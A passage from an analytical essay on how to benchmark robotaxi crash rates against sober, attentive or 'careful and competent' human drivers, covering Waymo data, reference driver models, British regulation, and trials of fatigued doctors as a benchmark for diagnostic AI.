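average rate = sober rate × (1 − s + sr)

and dividing by the bracket gives

sober rate = average rate / (1 − s + sr)

If, for example, *s* is 2% and *r* is 10, the bracket is 0.98 + 0.20 = 1.18, so the average driver crashes 18% more often than a sober one. Waymo's rate in the IIHS study was 0.32 of the average, or 0.32 × 1.18 ≈ 0.38 of the sober rate. Its advantage therefore falls from 68% over the average driver to about 62% over sober drivers. In San Francisco, the advantage falls from 35% to about 23%.

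On these assumptions, impaired drivers account for 0.20 / 1.18, or 17%, of crashes, which is at least plausible. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety studied videos of drivers' eyelids before crashes and found drowsiness in roughly 9% of all crashes and 10.6% of those serious enough to report to the police. The second figure would leave 6% or 7% for drink and drugs. At ten times the risk, impaired people would have to drive almost a quarter of all miles to account for the whole 68% advantage, though 6% of miles would be enough to account for the advantage in San Francisco.

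Published estimates of *s* and *r* come from a naturalistic driving study that used cameras and sensors to record more than 3,500 volunteers as they drove. According to NEJM Journal Watch, researchers saw signs of impairment from drink, drugs, drowsiness or strong emotion in 1.92% of ordinary driving, and impairment raised the risk of a crash 5.2 times. The assumed 2% is close to the measured share, but the assumed tenfold risk is about twice the measured one. With the measured values, the bracket is only 1.08, and Waymo's advantage over unimpaired drivers is 65%.

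These numbers do not fit the formula perfectly. The comparison group was "model driving", meaning alert, attentive and sober driving, according to slides from VTTI, the Virginia Tech institute that analysed the recordings. Most unimpaired drivers are not that good, so their risk is higher and the true *r* relative to them is below 5.2. On the other hand, people who let researchers film them may drink less before driving than others, and a camera can miss a driver who is over the limit but looks normal.

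Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, used data from the same study to build the benchmark that Waymo lacks. He calculated that model driving made up about 19% of driving but 12% of crashes. He estimated 2,020 crashes per 100 million miles for all drivers, 1,954 for unimpaired drivers and 1,347 for model drivers. These rates are high because the cameras and sensors also recorded low-speed bumps that did no damage. Applying his ratios to the IIHS results gives the first, second and last rows of this table.

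| Human benchmark | Average rate divided by this benchmark | Waymo's advantage, four cities | Waymo's advantage, San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drivers | 1.00 | 68% | 35% |
| Unimpaired drivers, Goodall | 1.03 | 67% | 33% |
| Unimpaired drivers, measured *s* and *r* | 1.08 | 65% | 30% |
| Unimpaired drivers, assumed 2% and 10 | 1.18 | 62% | 23% |
| Model drivers, Goodall | 1.50 | 52% | 3% |

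Excluding impaired drivers from the human benchmark reduces the robotaxis' advantage surprisingly little. Also excluding inattentive and reckless drivers reduces it a lot, and nearly eliminates it in San Francisco, because distraction is so common. It was present in 52% of the ordinary driving that researchers sampled and in 68% of the crashes. Ordinary distraction, such as glancing at a phone, matters more for most crashes than drunk driving does, though drunk drivers are a more vivid example to use in defense of robotaxis.

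Alcohol is involved in close to a third of American road deaths, so fatal crashes and minor ones need different corrections for impaired driving. If impaired drivers accounted for 30% of some kind of crash but only 2% of miles, sober drivers' rate for that kind of crash would be 0.70 / 0.98, or about 71%, of the average for all drivers. Waymo's claimed 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes would then be about 93% against sober drivers, but a system with only 25% fewer such crashes than average would be slightly worse than a sober driver.

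In 2020, IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* estimated that automated cars would avoid only about a third of crashes by seeing better than people and never being incapacitated. To avoid the rest, companies would have to program the cars to put safety first. Waymo's 68% reduction is about twice what the institute expected from better perception and sobriety alone, so its cars probably also drive more cautiously than people do.

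### Which trips the cars replace

A city that wants fewer crashes needs to know who would have driven in place of robotaxis. If enough of those drivers would have been impaired, robotaxis could reduce crashes even if they drive worse than a sober person.

Take a robotaxi that crashes 1.5 times as often as a sober person. Suppose that impaired people would have driven a share *p* of the trips it replaces, at ten times the sober risk. If the sober risk is 1, the average human risk on those trips is

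(1 − p) + 10p = 1 + 9p

The robotaxi lowers the total when 1.5 is less than 1 + 9*p*, which means *p* must be more than about 5.6%. With the measured risk of 5.2 in place of the assumed 10, *p* must be more than 11.9%. Both thresholds assume that the trips are equally long and that people take no extra trips.

If this robotaxi replaced a random selection of trips, 2% of them driven by impaired people, it would cause 27% more crashes than the drivers it replaced. If the same robotaxi, with the same error rate, picked up passengers only outside bars at closing time, and half of them would otherwise have driven home drunk, it would prevent nearly three-quarters of the crashes on those trips.

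If the IIHS result holds, Waymo's cars crash less often than sober drivers, so they are safer whichever drivers they replace. For a less safe system, it matters which drivers are replaced. A commenter on *Humans are very reliable agents*, an essay that Alyssa Vance published on the forum LessWrong in 2022, pointed out that robotaxis first take work from taxi drivers, who are probably sober. The commenter added that if robotaxis are cheaper, they may attract people who would otherwise have driven drunk or tired. Both effects are plausible, and their balance probably depends on price and time of night.

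*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compares robotaxis with professional drivers. It uses crashes that Uber reported to California's regulator for trips in San Francisco in 2020, and crashes of driverless Waymo and Cruise cars there in 2022 and 2023. (Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, has since closed.) Uber drivers had 15.5 crashes per million miles, Waymo 14.1 and Cruise about 59 or 64, depending on which of its two permits the cars were using.

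The Waymo figure comes from only 14 crashes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 24 per million miles. Chen and Shladover say the samples are too small to show whether the automated systems were safer than people. Uber's drivers may also not report minor crashes that a robotaxi company has to report. They are probably sober, but they work long hours and are younger and more often male than the city's drivers as a whole, which raises their risk of crashing.

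Still, the example shows how hard it is to justify a poor system by the drunk drivers it would replace. If the figures are taken at face value, Cruise's cars crashed about 3.8 times as often as Uber drivers. If the Uber drivers stand in for sober drivers, such a car lowers total risk only where drunk people would have driven more than 31% of the trips it replaces.

Some robotaxi miles do not replace human-driven miles. Streetsblog SF cites a report that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars do, and it argues that public transport is far safer than any kind of car. Waymo answers that total mileage would have to rise by more than 80% before robotaxis caused a net increase in crashes. The required rise is actually much larger, because with 82% fewer crashes per mile, each human-driven mile would have to be replaced by about 5.6 robotaxi miles. Empty driving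 alone is very unlikely to add that much. Passengers who would otherwise have taken the bus are an exception, because their robotaxi trips add risk without taking a driver off the road.

### A different mix of crashes

Jang's preprint examines what kinds of crashes automated cars have rather than how often they crash, so it can include companies that do not publish their mileage. Jang compared 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes, using a language model to sort the companies' written descriptions into the government's categories. To guard against differences in reporting, Jang accepted a result only if it held under several definitions of a reportable crash.

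Single-vehicle crashes, such as running off the road or into a pole, made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, at 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share depending on the definitions used. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path also made up a smaller share, at 0.23 to 0.46 times the human one. Single-vehicle crashes were also rarer per mile. IIHS found 85% fewer of them, and Waymo reports 2 that injured someone, compared with 72 expected from its human benchmark. People who fall asleep while driving, as one of Lowrie and Brownlow's volunteers did in the simulator, would be expected to have this sort of crash.

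Rear-end crashes show the largest difference between automated cars and human drivers in which vehicle hits the other. Jang found about 12 serious rear-end crashes in which an automated car hit another vehicle for every 100 in which another vehicle hit an automated car. Among human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Teoh and colleagues found that, per mile, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did and were hit from behind 40% less often. These reductions imply a ratio of 0.15 (0.09 divided by 0.60), close to Jang's 0.12.

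Jang raises the possibility that robotaxis provoke some rear-end collisions by braking abruptly for no good reason, even though they are the vehicles struck. The 40% reduction is evidence against this, because cars that provoked such crashes should have more of them per mile than human drivers do. Other people do cause a larger share of the crashes that remain. In Waymo's data, rear-end collisions make up about half of its injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of the injury crashes expected from human drivers.

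Automated cars are also stationary more often than human-driven cars when something hits them. In crashes between vehicles on crossing roads, 20% of the automated cars were stationary at impact, compared with 0.4% of human-driven ones. In sideswipes between vehicles travelling the same way, the figures were 65% and 6%. The automated cars may have detected the danger and stopped in time, or they may have stopped somewhere that no person would. These figures don't show which.

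Jang's findings need some caution because the companies write the crash descriptions, and the language model's readings tended to reflect their point of view. It identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other party. Jang therefore based the rear-end result on the contact points, but the result on turning crashes depends on the model's reading, and Jang could not check it directly. Also, most of the driverless incidents involve Waymo.

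Crash statistics can miss a kind of failure that is rare among human drivers. In 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, and a Cruise robotaxi then dragged her 20 feet. A sober person who had just seen someone get hurt would be expected to stop and check where she was before moving again. A table of crash rates counts the event as one injury crash, the same as a minor collision that leaves someone with a sore neck.

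The table omits other failures because they don't cause a crash. Streetsblog SF criticizes the IIHS study for leaving out Waymo cars that passed school buses, blocked emergency vehicles or parked in bicycle lanes. Human drivers do these things too, but each driver's bad habits are their own. Cars in a fleet run much the same software, so one fault can recur across a whole city until the company corrects it. A low crash rate is therefore weak evidence about a rare fault that hasn't yet occurred in circumstances where it would cause a crash.

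### How high a bar the average driver sets

Vance's *Humans are very reliable agents* argues that people drive very reliably. Americans suffer about one traffic death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal failure in 10 billion decisions. A very good language model of the time, trained by Redwood Research to avoid one kind of bad output, failed about 3 times in 100,000. Vance concluded that AI was impressive on average but far behind people in the worst case, and that this was why self-driving cars seemed stuck while other kinds of AI advanced quickly.

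Vance said that it hardly mattered whether one counted drunk drivers, which is right at that scale, since leaving out a third of the deaths would change the estimate from 10 billion to about 15 billion. The count of decisions is less sound. Commenters objected that most driving decisions are not life-or-death, since a driver who drifts out of lane can steer back, and that engineers have designed roads and cars to tolerate mistakes. A road death usually takes several failures in a row, whereas every failure counted in the language model's score. The calculation therefore compares a whole system of driver, car and road with one component of a machine.

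The conclusion about cars is also out of date. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death in 271 million miles. By Vance's method, that is one in roughly 9 billion decisions, compared with one in about 480 million for the company's human benchmark. Waymo's system, like the human one, is much more than a single model, and its cars can get advice from remote staff in confusing situations. Vance expected AI to reach human reliability eventually, with each extra step requiring a great deal of engineering.

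Average driving can be extremely reliable per decision and still kill many people, because people drive so much. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and at 1.13 deaths per 100 million miles, that comes to about 36,000 deaths. Streetsblog SF calls safer-than-human driving "better than nothing" but "still an unlivable standard". Goodall also objects to the average as a benchmark, because a car that crashes at the average rate is statistically somewhere between a drunk driver and a sober one, and drunk driving is illegal.

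Members of the public also seem to want automated cars to be safer than the average human driver. Goodall describes a survey of 499 people in Tianjin, from which researchers concluded that automated cars would be tolerable if they were 75–80% safer than human drivers and broadly acceptable at 99%. The questionnaire had told people that roads were about four times safer than they are in the United States, which may have distorted the answers. In an American survey of 504 people, 81% rated themselves safer than the median driver, and the typical respondent wanted an automated car to be somewhat safer than they believed themselves to be. Since at most half of all drivers can be safer than the median, some respondents were basing their standard on an overestimate of their own safety.

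Changing Lanes points out that when regulators hold back a car that is already safer than the average driver in order to make it safer still, people go on driving the miles it would have covered, and some of them are drunk or exhausted. But the essay also finds this argument too broad, because it would justify allowing any car that was better than average overall, however it behaved around children. The essay adds that a car that met a stricter standard would take drunk drivers off the road just as well.

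## The sober, attentive driver as the standard

The crash rate of sober drivers can only be estimated. One alternative is to model on a computer how a sober, attentive person would respond to a particular emergency, and to test the automated car in the same emergency. Waymo has published models of alert drivers since 2022. A second alternative is to set a standard for good driving and refuse to license a car that falls below it. Britain wrote a standard of good driving into the Automated Vehicles Act 2024.

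### A simulated driver who never looks away

Waymo's first reference driver model, a computer model of how a specified kind of human driver would respond to a traffic conflict, is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* specifies a driver who looks through the windscreen at the road ahead throughout the conflict and is neither sleepy nor intoxicated. Waymo concedes that no real person is so consistently attentive.

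Deciding how long this driver takes to react is the hard part. In a typical laboratory experiment, volunteers respond to a sound or a brake light, so the researcher knows when to start timing, but on a road a hazard may develop gradually. In NIEON, timing starts when events depart from what the driver expected, which Waymo calls surprise, and the delay then depends on how fast the situation develops. The simulated driver reacts quickly if the car in front brakes hard, but takes longer if a car edges out of a side road, because at first nothing looks wrong. Waymo says traditional methods overestimate reaction times in sudden emergencies and underestimate them in gradual ones. It based NIEON's timings on recordings of everyday driving, and uses another model to determine how the driver brakes or swerves.

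Waymo tested its software on fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona. Researchers reconstructed each crash on a computer and replaced one of the human drivers with the software. Chen and Shladover report that this original study covered 72 crashes, and that the software avoided or made less severe all of them except those in which another vehicle hit its car from behind. But some of the drivers it replaced may have been drunk or drowsy, so the result did not show how the software compares with a sober person.

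In *Collision avoidance effectiveness of an automated driving system*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues ran simulations to compare Waymo's software with NIEON, a model of a sober driver who is always watching the road. They used crashes in which another road user did something sudden and the tested car had to respond, and found 16 in which Waymo's car got into a conflict. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the 16 crashes (75%) and NIEON prevented 10 (62.5%). The software removed 93% of the risk of serious injury and NIEON removed 84%, so the remaining risk was more than twice as high with NIEON.

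A gap of two crashes is weak evidence of a difference between the drivers. Scanlon and colleagues report that Waymo's software did better than NIEON in all 16 events. In at least six of them neither driver crashed (12 + 10 − 16), so there the claim presumably means that the software did no worse. If it never did worse, the drivers differed on whether the crash was prevented in exactly two events, and both events would favor the software by chance one time in four if the drivers were equally good. The injury figures are more informative because they also include crashes that either driver made less severe.

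In April 2026 the engineering society SAE published *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes Waymo's system as currently deployed, but it reports the same 16 conflicts and percentages, so it adds no evidence about how newer software would perform.

### Where the simulated driver starts

Scanlon and colleagues distinguish avoiding a conflict from avoiding a collision once a conflict has begun. NIEON applies only to the second. It starts from the speed and position that the automated system had chosen, so its result depends partly on how well the system drove beforehand. In the Chandler simulations, Waymo's software prevented more than half of the potentially avoidable crashes without any urgent manoeuvre, for instance by slowing down to let another car turn, but none of these successes count among the 16.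 The method also hides any failure to slow down, because NIEON starts at the same speed as the system.

According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), its car in the Santa Monica crash braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child, whereas a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Since the energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, the car hit her with less than a fifth of the energy that the human driver would have. But the comparison assumes that the human was also driving at 17 mph, so it leaves out whether an attentive driver would have been going slower.

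A rough calculation shows how much that matters. The distance a driver needs in order to stop is

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

where *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time and *a* the deceleration. Suppose the human takes 1 second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road. A driver who was doing 17 mph and hit the child at 14 mph must have begun reacting about 8.9 metres away. From the same distance, a driver doing 15 mph would hit her at about 8 mph, and a driver doing 12 mph would stop with 1.5 metres to spare. If the reaction takes half a second instead, the starting distance shrinks to 5.1 metres and the driver doing 12 mph still stops in time. So an ordinary person who had slowed down beforehand might not have hit her at all.

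Whether a careful driver would have slowed down depends on what they could have seen. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. At about 8:30 on a school morning, the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It was in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The nine-year-old got out of the last one and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a large SUV.

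The car was well below the speed limit. NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, still opened an investigation into whether it had exercised appropriate caution given the other children nearby (*ODI Resume*, 2026). Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, told Axios that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted earlier or taken another route (*Robot vs. human*, 2026). He added that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. A model that starts when the child appears cannot settle whether a careful driver would have acted earlier, however accurate its reaction time is.

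### ReD, a driver who has to choose

In June 2026 Waymo introduced a model called ReD, for Reference Driver, developed with the Dutch university TU Delft. NIEON mainly models when a person reacts, while ReD also simulates how the driver's beliefs change during the emergency and which manoeuvre they choose.

Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, explain how it works, and *Nature Communications* published Schumann and colleagues' final version in 2026. The model rests on active inference, a theory from neuroscience according to which living things act so as to keep their observations close to what they expect and prefer. A driver prefers to keep up speed, stay in lane, avoid harsh braking and, above all, not crash. The simulated driver repeats the same cycle in short steps:

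1. It perceives another car through the size of the car's image on the retina and the rate at which that image grows. Growth below a threshold is invisible, so the driver may not notice at first that a distant car is braking.
2. It predicts many possible paths for the other car. It favours paths that obey the rules of the road until the other car breaks a rule.
3. It adds up surprise, a measure of how badly its current plan now fits its preferences.
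4. When the total reaches a threshold, it compares a limited number of new plans and picks the one with the least expected surprise.

In one simulation, the driver takes 0.6 seconds to perceive that the car ahead has begun to brake. Surprise takes another 0.6 seconds to reach the threshold, and moving a foot to the brake takes 0.2 seconds. The model thus produces the response time of 1.4 seconds, which a simpler model would use as an input.

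Schumann and colleagues tuned the model by hand on two situations, a braking car ahead and an oncoming car that swerves into the driver's lane. They then tested it, without retuning, on a third, a car that turns into the driver's path at a junction. When the oncoming car approached at an angle that left no clear escape, most of the volunteers in a University of Leeds simulator study crashed, and the model crashed in 82.3% of runs. The researchers had limited how many plans the model could consider, because people under time pressure cannot consider many options either. When they let it consider ten times as many, it crashed in 51.6% of runs.

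ReD models people well, but this accuracy makes it a questionable standard for them. Waymo presents it as a benchmark for a "careful, competent" driver, yet Schumann and colleagues fitted it to what drivers actually did. An automated car that crashed in four out of five such encounters would match the model. That may be fair if nobody could do better, but a legal standard concerns how drivers ought to behave, and the Leeds study measured how they do behave.

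Waymo also says that ReD can model how a competent driver anticipates risks and avoids conflicts, which would fix NIEON's main weakness. The paper's three situations, none of which involves a row of cars outside a school, do not test this. In each, another car causes the conflict, and the researchers set the simulated driver's starting speed.

### A benchmark made by the company under test

Waymo helped build both models it measures its cars against, and four of the seven people who wrote the ReD paper work there. Small choices in such a model have large effects. With the braking assumed above, Waymo's whole advantage in Santa Monica (under 6 mph against 14) would have disappeared if the modeled human had reacted about 0.3 seconds sooner.

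Waymo has eased this worry somewhat by publishing its methods in peer-reviewed papers and releasing ReD's research code under a non-commercial licence, so academics can check whether the simulated human is too slow. They would still need Waymo's software to repeat the other half of the comparison.

A driver model based on a regulation can still set a low standard. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) tested several driver models in thousands of simulated motorway conflicts. The one based on an existing UN regulation for automated lane-keeping crashed in 349 of 3,620 simulations in which another car cut in, and came within a second of a collision in 2,249 (62%). Another model, built around safe following distances, crashed in 266 and came that close in only 157. The regulatory model slows down only once a collision is already near, so an automated car could match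 it and still frighten its passengers.

Koopman's main objection would apply even to a perfect model. In Safe Autonomy's *The NIEON Driver Benchmark and the Two-Sided Coin for AV safety* (2022), he welcomed NIEON as a goal because it ends the argument over whether to compare a car with a tired 16-year-old or a rested professional. But he said that, besides doing well where people fail, a safe car must also handle the situations that people handle well. Waymo's simulations include only crashes that human drivers had, so they don't test for mistakes that people would not make. As examples, he mentioned a Waymo car that was confused by traffic cones and an automated truck that hit a barrier because of an ill-considered start-up procedure.

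Suppose, with invented numbers, that people crash in 10 of every million situations. An automated car prevents 9 of those 10 crashes but has 12 new ones in situations that people handle easily. It would score 90% in a simulation of the 10 human crashes, but on the road it would crash 13 times per million situations, more often than people do.

Measured crash rates include new kinds of crash as well as old ones, and Waymo's rates are now low enough that a result like this is unlikely for its ordinary crashes. Koopman's objection remains strong for rare and severe failures, and for companies that have run simulations but driven few miles on the road.

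### The careful and competent driver in British law

Britain had to decide what to demand of automated cars before it had many of them. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, spent four years on the subject. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper that came out in June 2026, they proposed three possible standards. An automated car could have to be:

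- as safe as a competent and careful human driver;
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through his or her own fault;
- safer, overall, than the average human driver.

Everyone who responded to the Commissions agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. The Commissions therefore recommended in their January 2022 report that ministers set the standard. The then government proposed the careful and competent driver as the standard, which 56% of those it consulted supported and 39% opposed.

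British courts already judge drivers by this standard. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, someone drives carelessly if their driving falls below what is expected of a competent and careful driver, and dangerously if it falls far below. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 extends the idea to machines. It requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and making roads safer with them than without them.

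The consultation's draft statement sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers. The department rejects the average driver as the standard because the average includes people who are competent but not always careful, and people who are "impaired, distracted or intoxicated". If a company compares its cars with human drivers as evidence, the draft requires those drivers to represent unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding British drivers. The raw average that robotaxi companies usually cite would not meet this requirement.

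The draft contains ten principles and no target for crash rates. Cars should, for example, obey traffic law, respond to hazards proactively, adapt to road and weather conditions, and avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. The department says that fleets in Britain will be too small for some time to show whether they meet a numerical target, and that crash figures are available only once cars are on the road. A fleet would have to drive about 265 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was below the American average. A fleet in Britain would have to drive further, because Britain has fewer deaths per mile.

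Behaviour can be tested in advance, as it is for learner drivers, but the department then has to assume that cars which behave well in the test will be safe in use. An examiner can assume this of a learner who parks well and checks the mirrors, because people who can do these things can usually also recognise a fallen cyclist. Koopman's objection to simulated crashes applies here too, because a car might pass the test and fail at something no examiner would think to test in a person.

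### Too low, or too vague

Some respondents to the department's earlier call for evidence, in 2025, thought the standard too low, saying it was not high even for people and was unambitious for machines that never get tired. A survey report by DG Cities found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support. The department answers that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that the behaviours people suggested for one were largely the same as those they suggested for a careful and competent driver. It also fears that extra British requirements would delay the cars.

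The complaint about vagueness is harder to answer. The call for evidence produced no clear definition of the careful and competent driver. In six workshops that the department commissioned, members of the public often found the phrase ambiguous, though they liked it more once they understood that it meant better than average. One participant suggested the advanced driving test as a benchmark. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similarly concrete standard, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

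Reference driver models could make the phrase "sober, attentive driver" more precise, but only for part of driving. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues argue in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (2024) that virtual testing concentrates on avoiding collisions and lacks a way to assess driving as a whole. A collision-avoidance model does not measure, for example, the care of a driver who gives a wobbling cyclist extra room.

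The same standard appears in a draft regulation on automated driving from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which sets vehicle rules for many countries. It calls for safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers would also have to run a safety management system, report on their cars in use, and present a structured, evidence-based argument that the cars are free from unreasonable risk. In June 2026 the department expected the regulation to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopted it.

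The British consultation closed on 9 September 2026, but the standard is not yet final. According to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the Department for Transport will analyse the responses and Parliament must approve the final statement. techUK, a trade association for technology companies, supports the careful and competent standard but wants more guidance on what it means. ITS UK, a transport technology association, also supports the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). Clinch and Chamberlayne, lawyers at Stewarts, are more critical. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, they point out that the draft includes an instruction for cars to "be considerate around" vulnerable people, which sounds weaker than the standard it is supposed to express.

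### Why a drunk driver cannot set the standard

The law of negligence gives a reason to leave drunk drivers out of the benchmark, however many of them there are. It requires a person to take the care that a reasonable person would take in the circumstances, and courts do not lower that standard for someone who chose to get drunk. A driver who brakes half a second late after four pints cannot defend himself by showing that nobody could have braked faster after drinking that much. English law treats inexperience much the same way. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the Court of Appeal held a learner to the standard of a competent driver.

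If drunk driving is a breach of the duty of care, then society does not accept the crashes it causes. It holds the drivers liable and often punishes them. The average crash rate includes these crashes, so a company that defends its car by citing that average is using other people's breaches to justify a higher crash rate for its own product.

The rule concerns voluntary impairment. A driver who has a heart attack without warning is usually not negligent, but one who feels sleepy and keeps driving may well be. The same reasoning covers a driver who reads messages at the wheel, since distraction can be careless even though it is common. For robotaxis, the rule on distraction matters more than the rule on alcohol, because distraction contributes to far more ordinary crashes.

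In negligence cases, courts judge what a driver did on one occasion, whereas a regulator has to decide whether to allow millions of trips. Koopman's approach is closer to that of the courts. As Chen and Shladover describe his proposal, a company would be liable for a crash unless its car did what an attentive, unimpaired "reasonable human driver" would have done to reduce the risk. They add that it is unclear how anyone would evaluate this in practice. In a comment on his Substack newsletter, Koopman wrote that comparing robotaxis with humans is valid for individual incidents but not as a net statistic. He conceded that this is not the best approach on purely utilitarian grounds, but thought society would insist on it.

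### The cost of waiting

The utilitarian argument against a stricter standard is that people die while the cars are being improved to meet it. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made this argument in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND Corporation report that compared allowing automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In most of the scenarios they modelled, the earlier release saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades. On this view, a prevented death counts the same whether a drunk driver or a sober one would have caused it.

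About 36,000 people die on American roads each year. Suppose, for example, that automated cars drove 5% of the miles and were 10% safer than average. They would save 36,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 180 lives a year. Suppose also that the company could make them 33% safer within two years, whether or not it had released them. A rule that held the cars back until then would lead to 360 more deaths with no benefit, because a software update would have improved the released cars anyway.

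Now suppose the company takes four years to make the improvement if it can sell the cars immediately, but two years if it has to improve them first. Over those four years, early release saves 720 lives. The stricter rule saves none in the first two years and 594 in each of the next two, or 1,188 in all. So the argument for early release is strong if cars improve at least as fast on the road as they would under the stricter rule, but it fails if companies need the pressure of a standard to improve them quickly.

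The 33% is roughly what a careful and competent standard might require, since Goodall's alert, attentive and sober drivers crash about two-thirds as often as the average. Kalra and Groves argued mainly against much stricter standards than this. Waymo's measured crash rate is already below that of Goodall's model drivers, so leaving drunk and distracted people out of the benchmark need not delay a company with a similar record, at least on crash rates. It would delay weaker systems, but delaying them would do less harm because each mile they drive saves fewer lives.

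The department rejects a standard above careful and competent because waiting would postpone the safety benefits, but it does not extend that reasoning to cars only slightly safer than the average driver. Such cars would meet the Act's aim of making the roads safer overall, but not its requirement that they be as safe as careful and competent drivers. That requirement protects people like the child in Santa Monica, who are entitled to expect careful driving from any approaching vehicle, even when a less careful fleet would save more lives in total.

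Trials can reduce the conflict between the two aims. According to the government's press release *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026), Britain launched a pilot scheme for self-driving taxis and bus-like services in May 2026, before settling its permanent rules. Companies can gather evidence on British roads in the meantime, but they must show that their systems meet safety standards before carrying passengers.

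## Tired doctors and diagnostic AI

Unlike drunk driving, which is illegal, treating patients after a night without sleep is often part of a doctor's rota. Since 2017, the body that accredits American medical training has again allowed residents, doctors in specialist training, to work 24 to 28 hours at a stretch. That makes the exhausted doctor a tempting benchmark for diagnostic AI, but a fair comparison requires knowing how many of a tired doctor's mistakes come from tiredness. Two randomised trials of working hours offer evidence on this, with conflicting results.

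### Two trials of doctors' hours

Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues (2004), in *Effect of Reducing Interns’ Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors*, studied first-year residents (interns) in two intensive care units at a Boston hospital. On the traditional schedule, they worked 77 to 81 hours a week and up to 34 hours at a time. A new schedule cut this to 60 to 63 hours a week and about 16 hours at a time. Each intern worked one schedule in each unit, and the pairing of schedule and unit was random.

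Doctors followed the interns day and night and noted suspected mistakes. Two other doctors, who did not know which schedule the intern had been on, then classified each one. A serious error was one that harmed a patient or had substantial potential to do so. Interns made 136.0 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule, 36% more than the 100.1 on the shorter one. Serious diagnostic errors were 5.6 times as common on the traditional schedule, but that ratio is based on only 24 errors on the traditional schedule and 3 on the shorter one.

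Other staff caught about half of the interns' serious errors before they reached the patient. One intern miscalculated the difference between a heart patient's fluid intake and output by a factor of 100 and reported that the two nearly balanced. A nurse thought the patient looked overloaded with fluid and asked for a recheck, and the senior resident found the mistake. Partly because colleagues catch such errors, an intern's error rate is a poor guide to harm. Preventable injuries did not differ significantly between the schedules, although the trial was too small to detect a moderate difference. Software that made as many errors as the interns could do more harm if its errors were harder for a nurse to notice.

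*Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020) reports a much larger trial in six American children's intensive care units. Each unit spent eight months on a schedule with shifts of 24 hours or more and eight months on one without them. Without the long shifts, residents slept about 53 hours a week instead of 49 and did better on tests of alertness. But they made serious errors more often, at 97.1 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 79.0. After adjustment for differences between units and periods, the rate was 53% higher.

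The most likely explanation is workload. In Boston, the hospital had added a fourth intern to cover the shorter shifts. In the later trial, the average number of patients per resident rose from 6.7 to 8.8 when the long shifts ended. Workloads also varied widely between units before the change. According to Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts*, residents at one site had four or five patients each, and residents at another had ten. The three units with the heaviest workloads got worse on the new schedule, while the unit with the lightest workload improved.

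When Landrigan and colleagues adjusted for the number of patients per resident, the schedule without long shifts had 46% fewer errors. This result depended on how they grouped the workloads. When they sorted the same workloads into four groups, the reduction shrank to 26%, and with three groups it became an increase of 32%. They call the workload finding exploratory. Residents also handed over more patients each evening, which can also lead to mistakes, but handovers increased at all six units and only three got worse. Two other large trials, of surgical and medical residents, had found no change in deaths when hospitals limited shifts.

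None of this shows that exhaustion is harmless. The residents in the later trial were less tired but made more mistakes, probably because each of them had more to do. Removing drunk drivers from a crash rate leaves everybody else driving as before, but in a hospital somebody has to cover the hours that a tired doctor no longer works. A realistic "rested doctor" benchmark therefore has to include how many patients the doctor looks after and how often those patients are handed over to another doctor.

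### Colonoscopy through the day

Colonoscopy is one of the few tasks on which researchers have studied human fatigue and AI together. A doctor passes a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while searching for growths (polyps). The usual measure of how well a doctor searches is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a polyp that can turn into cancer. In a 2014 study by Corley and colleagues, each additional percentage point in a doctor's detection rate was associated with a 3% lower risk of cancer appearing between examinations.

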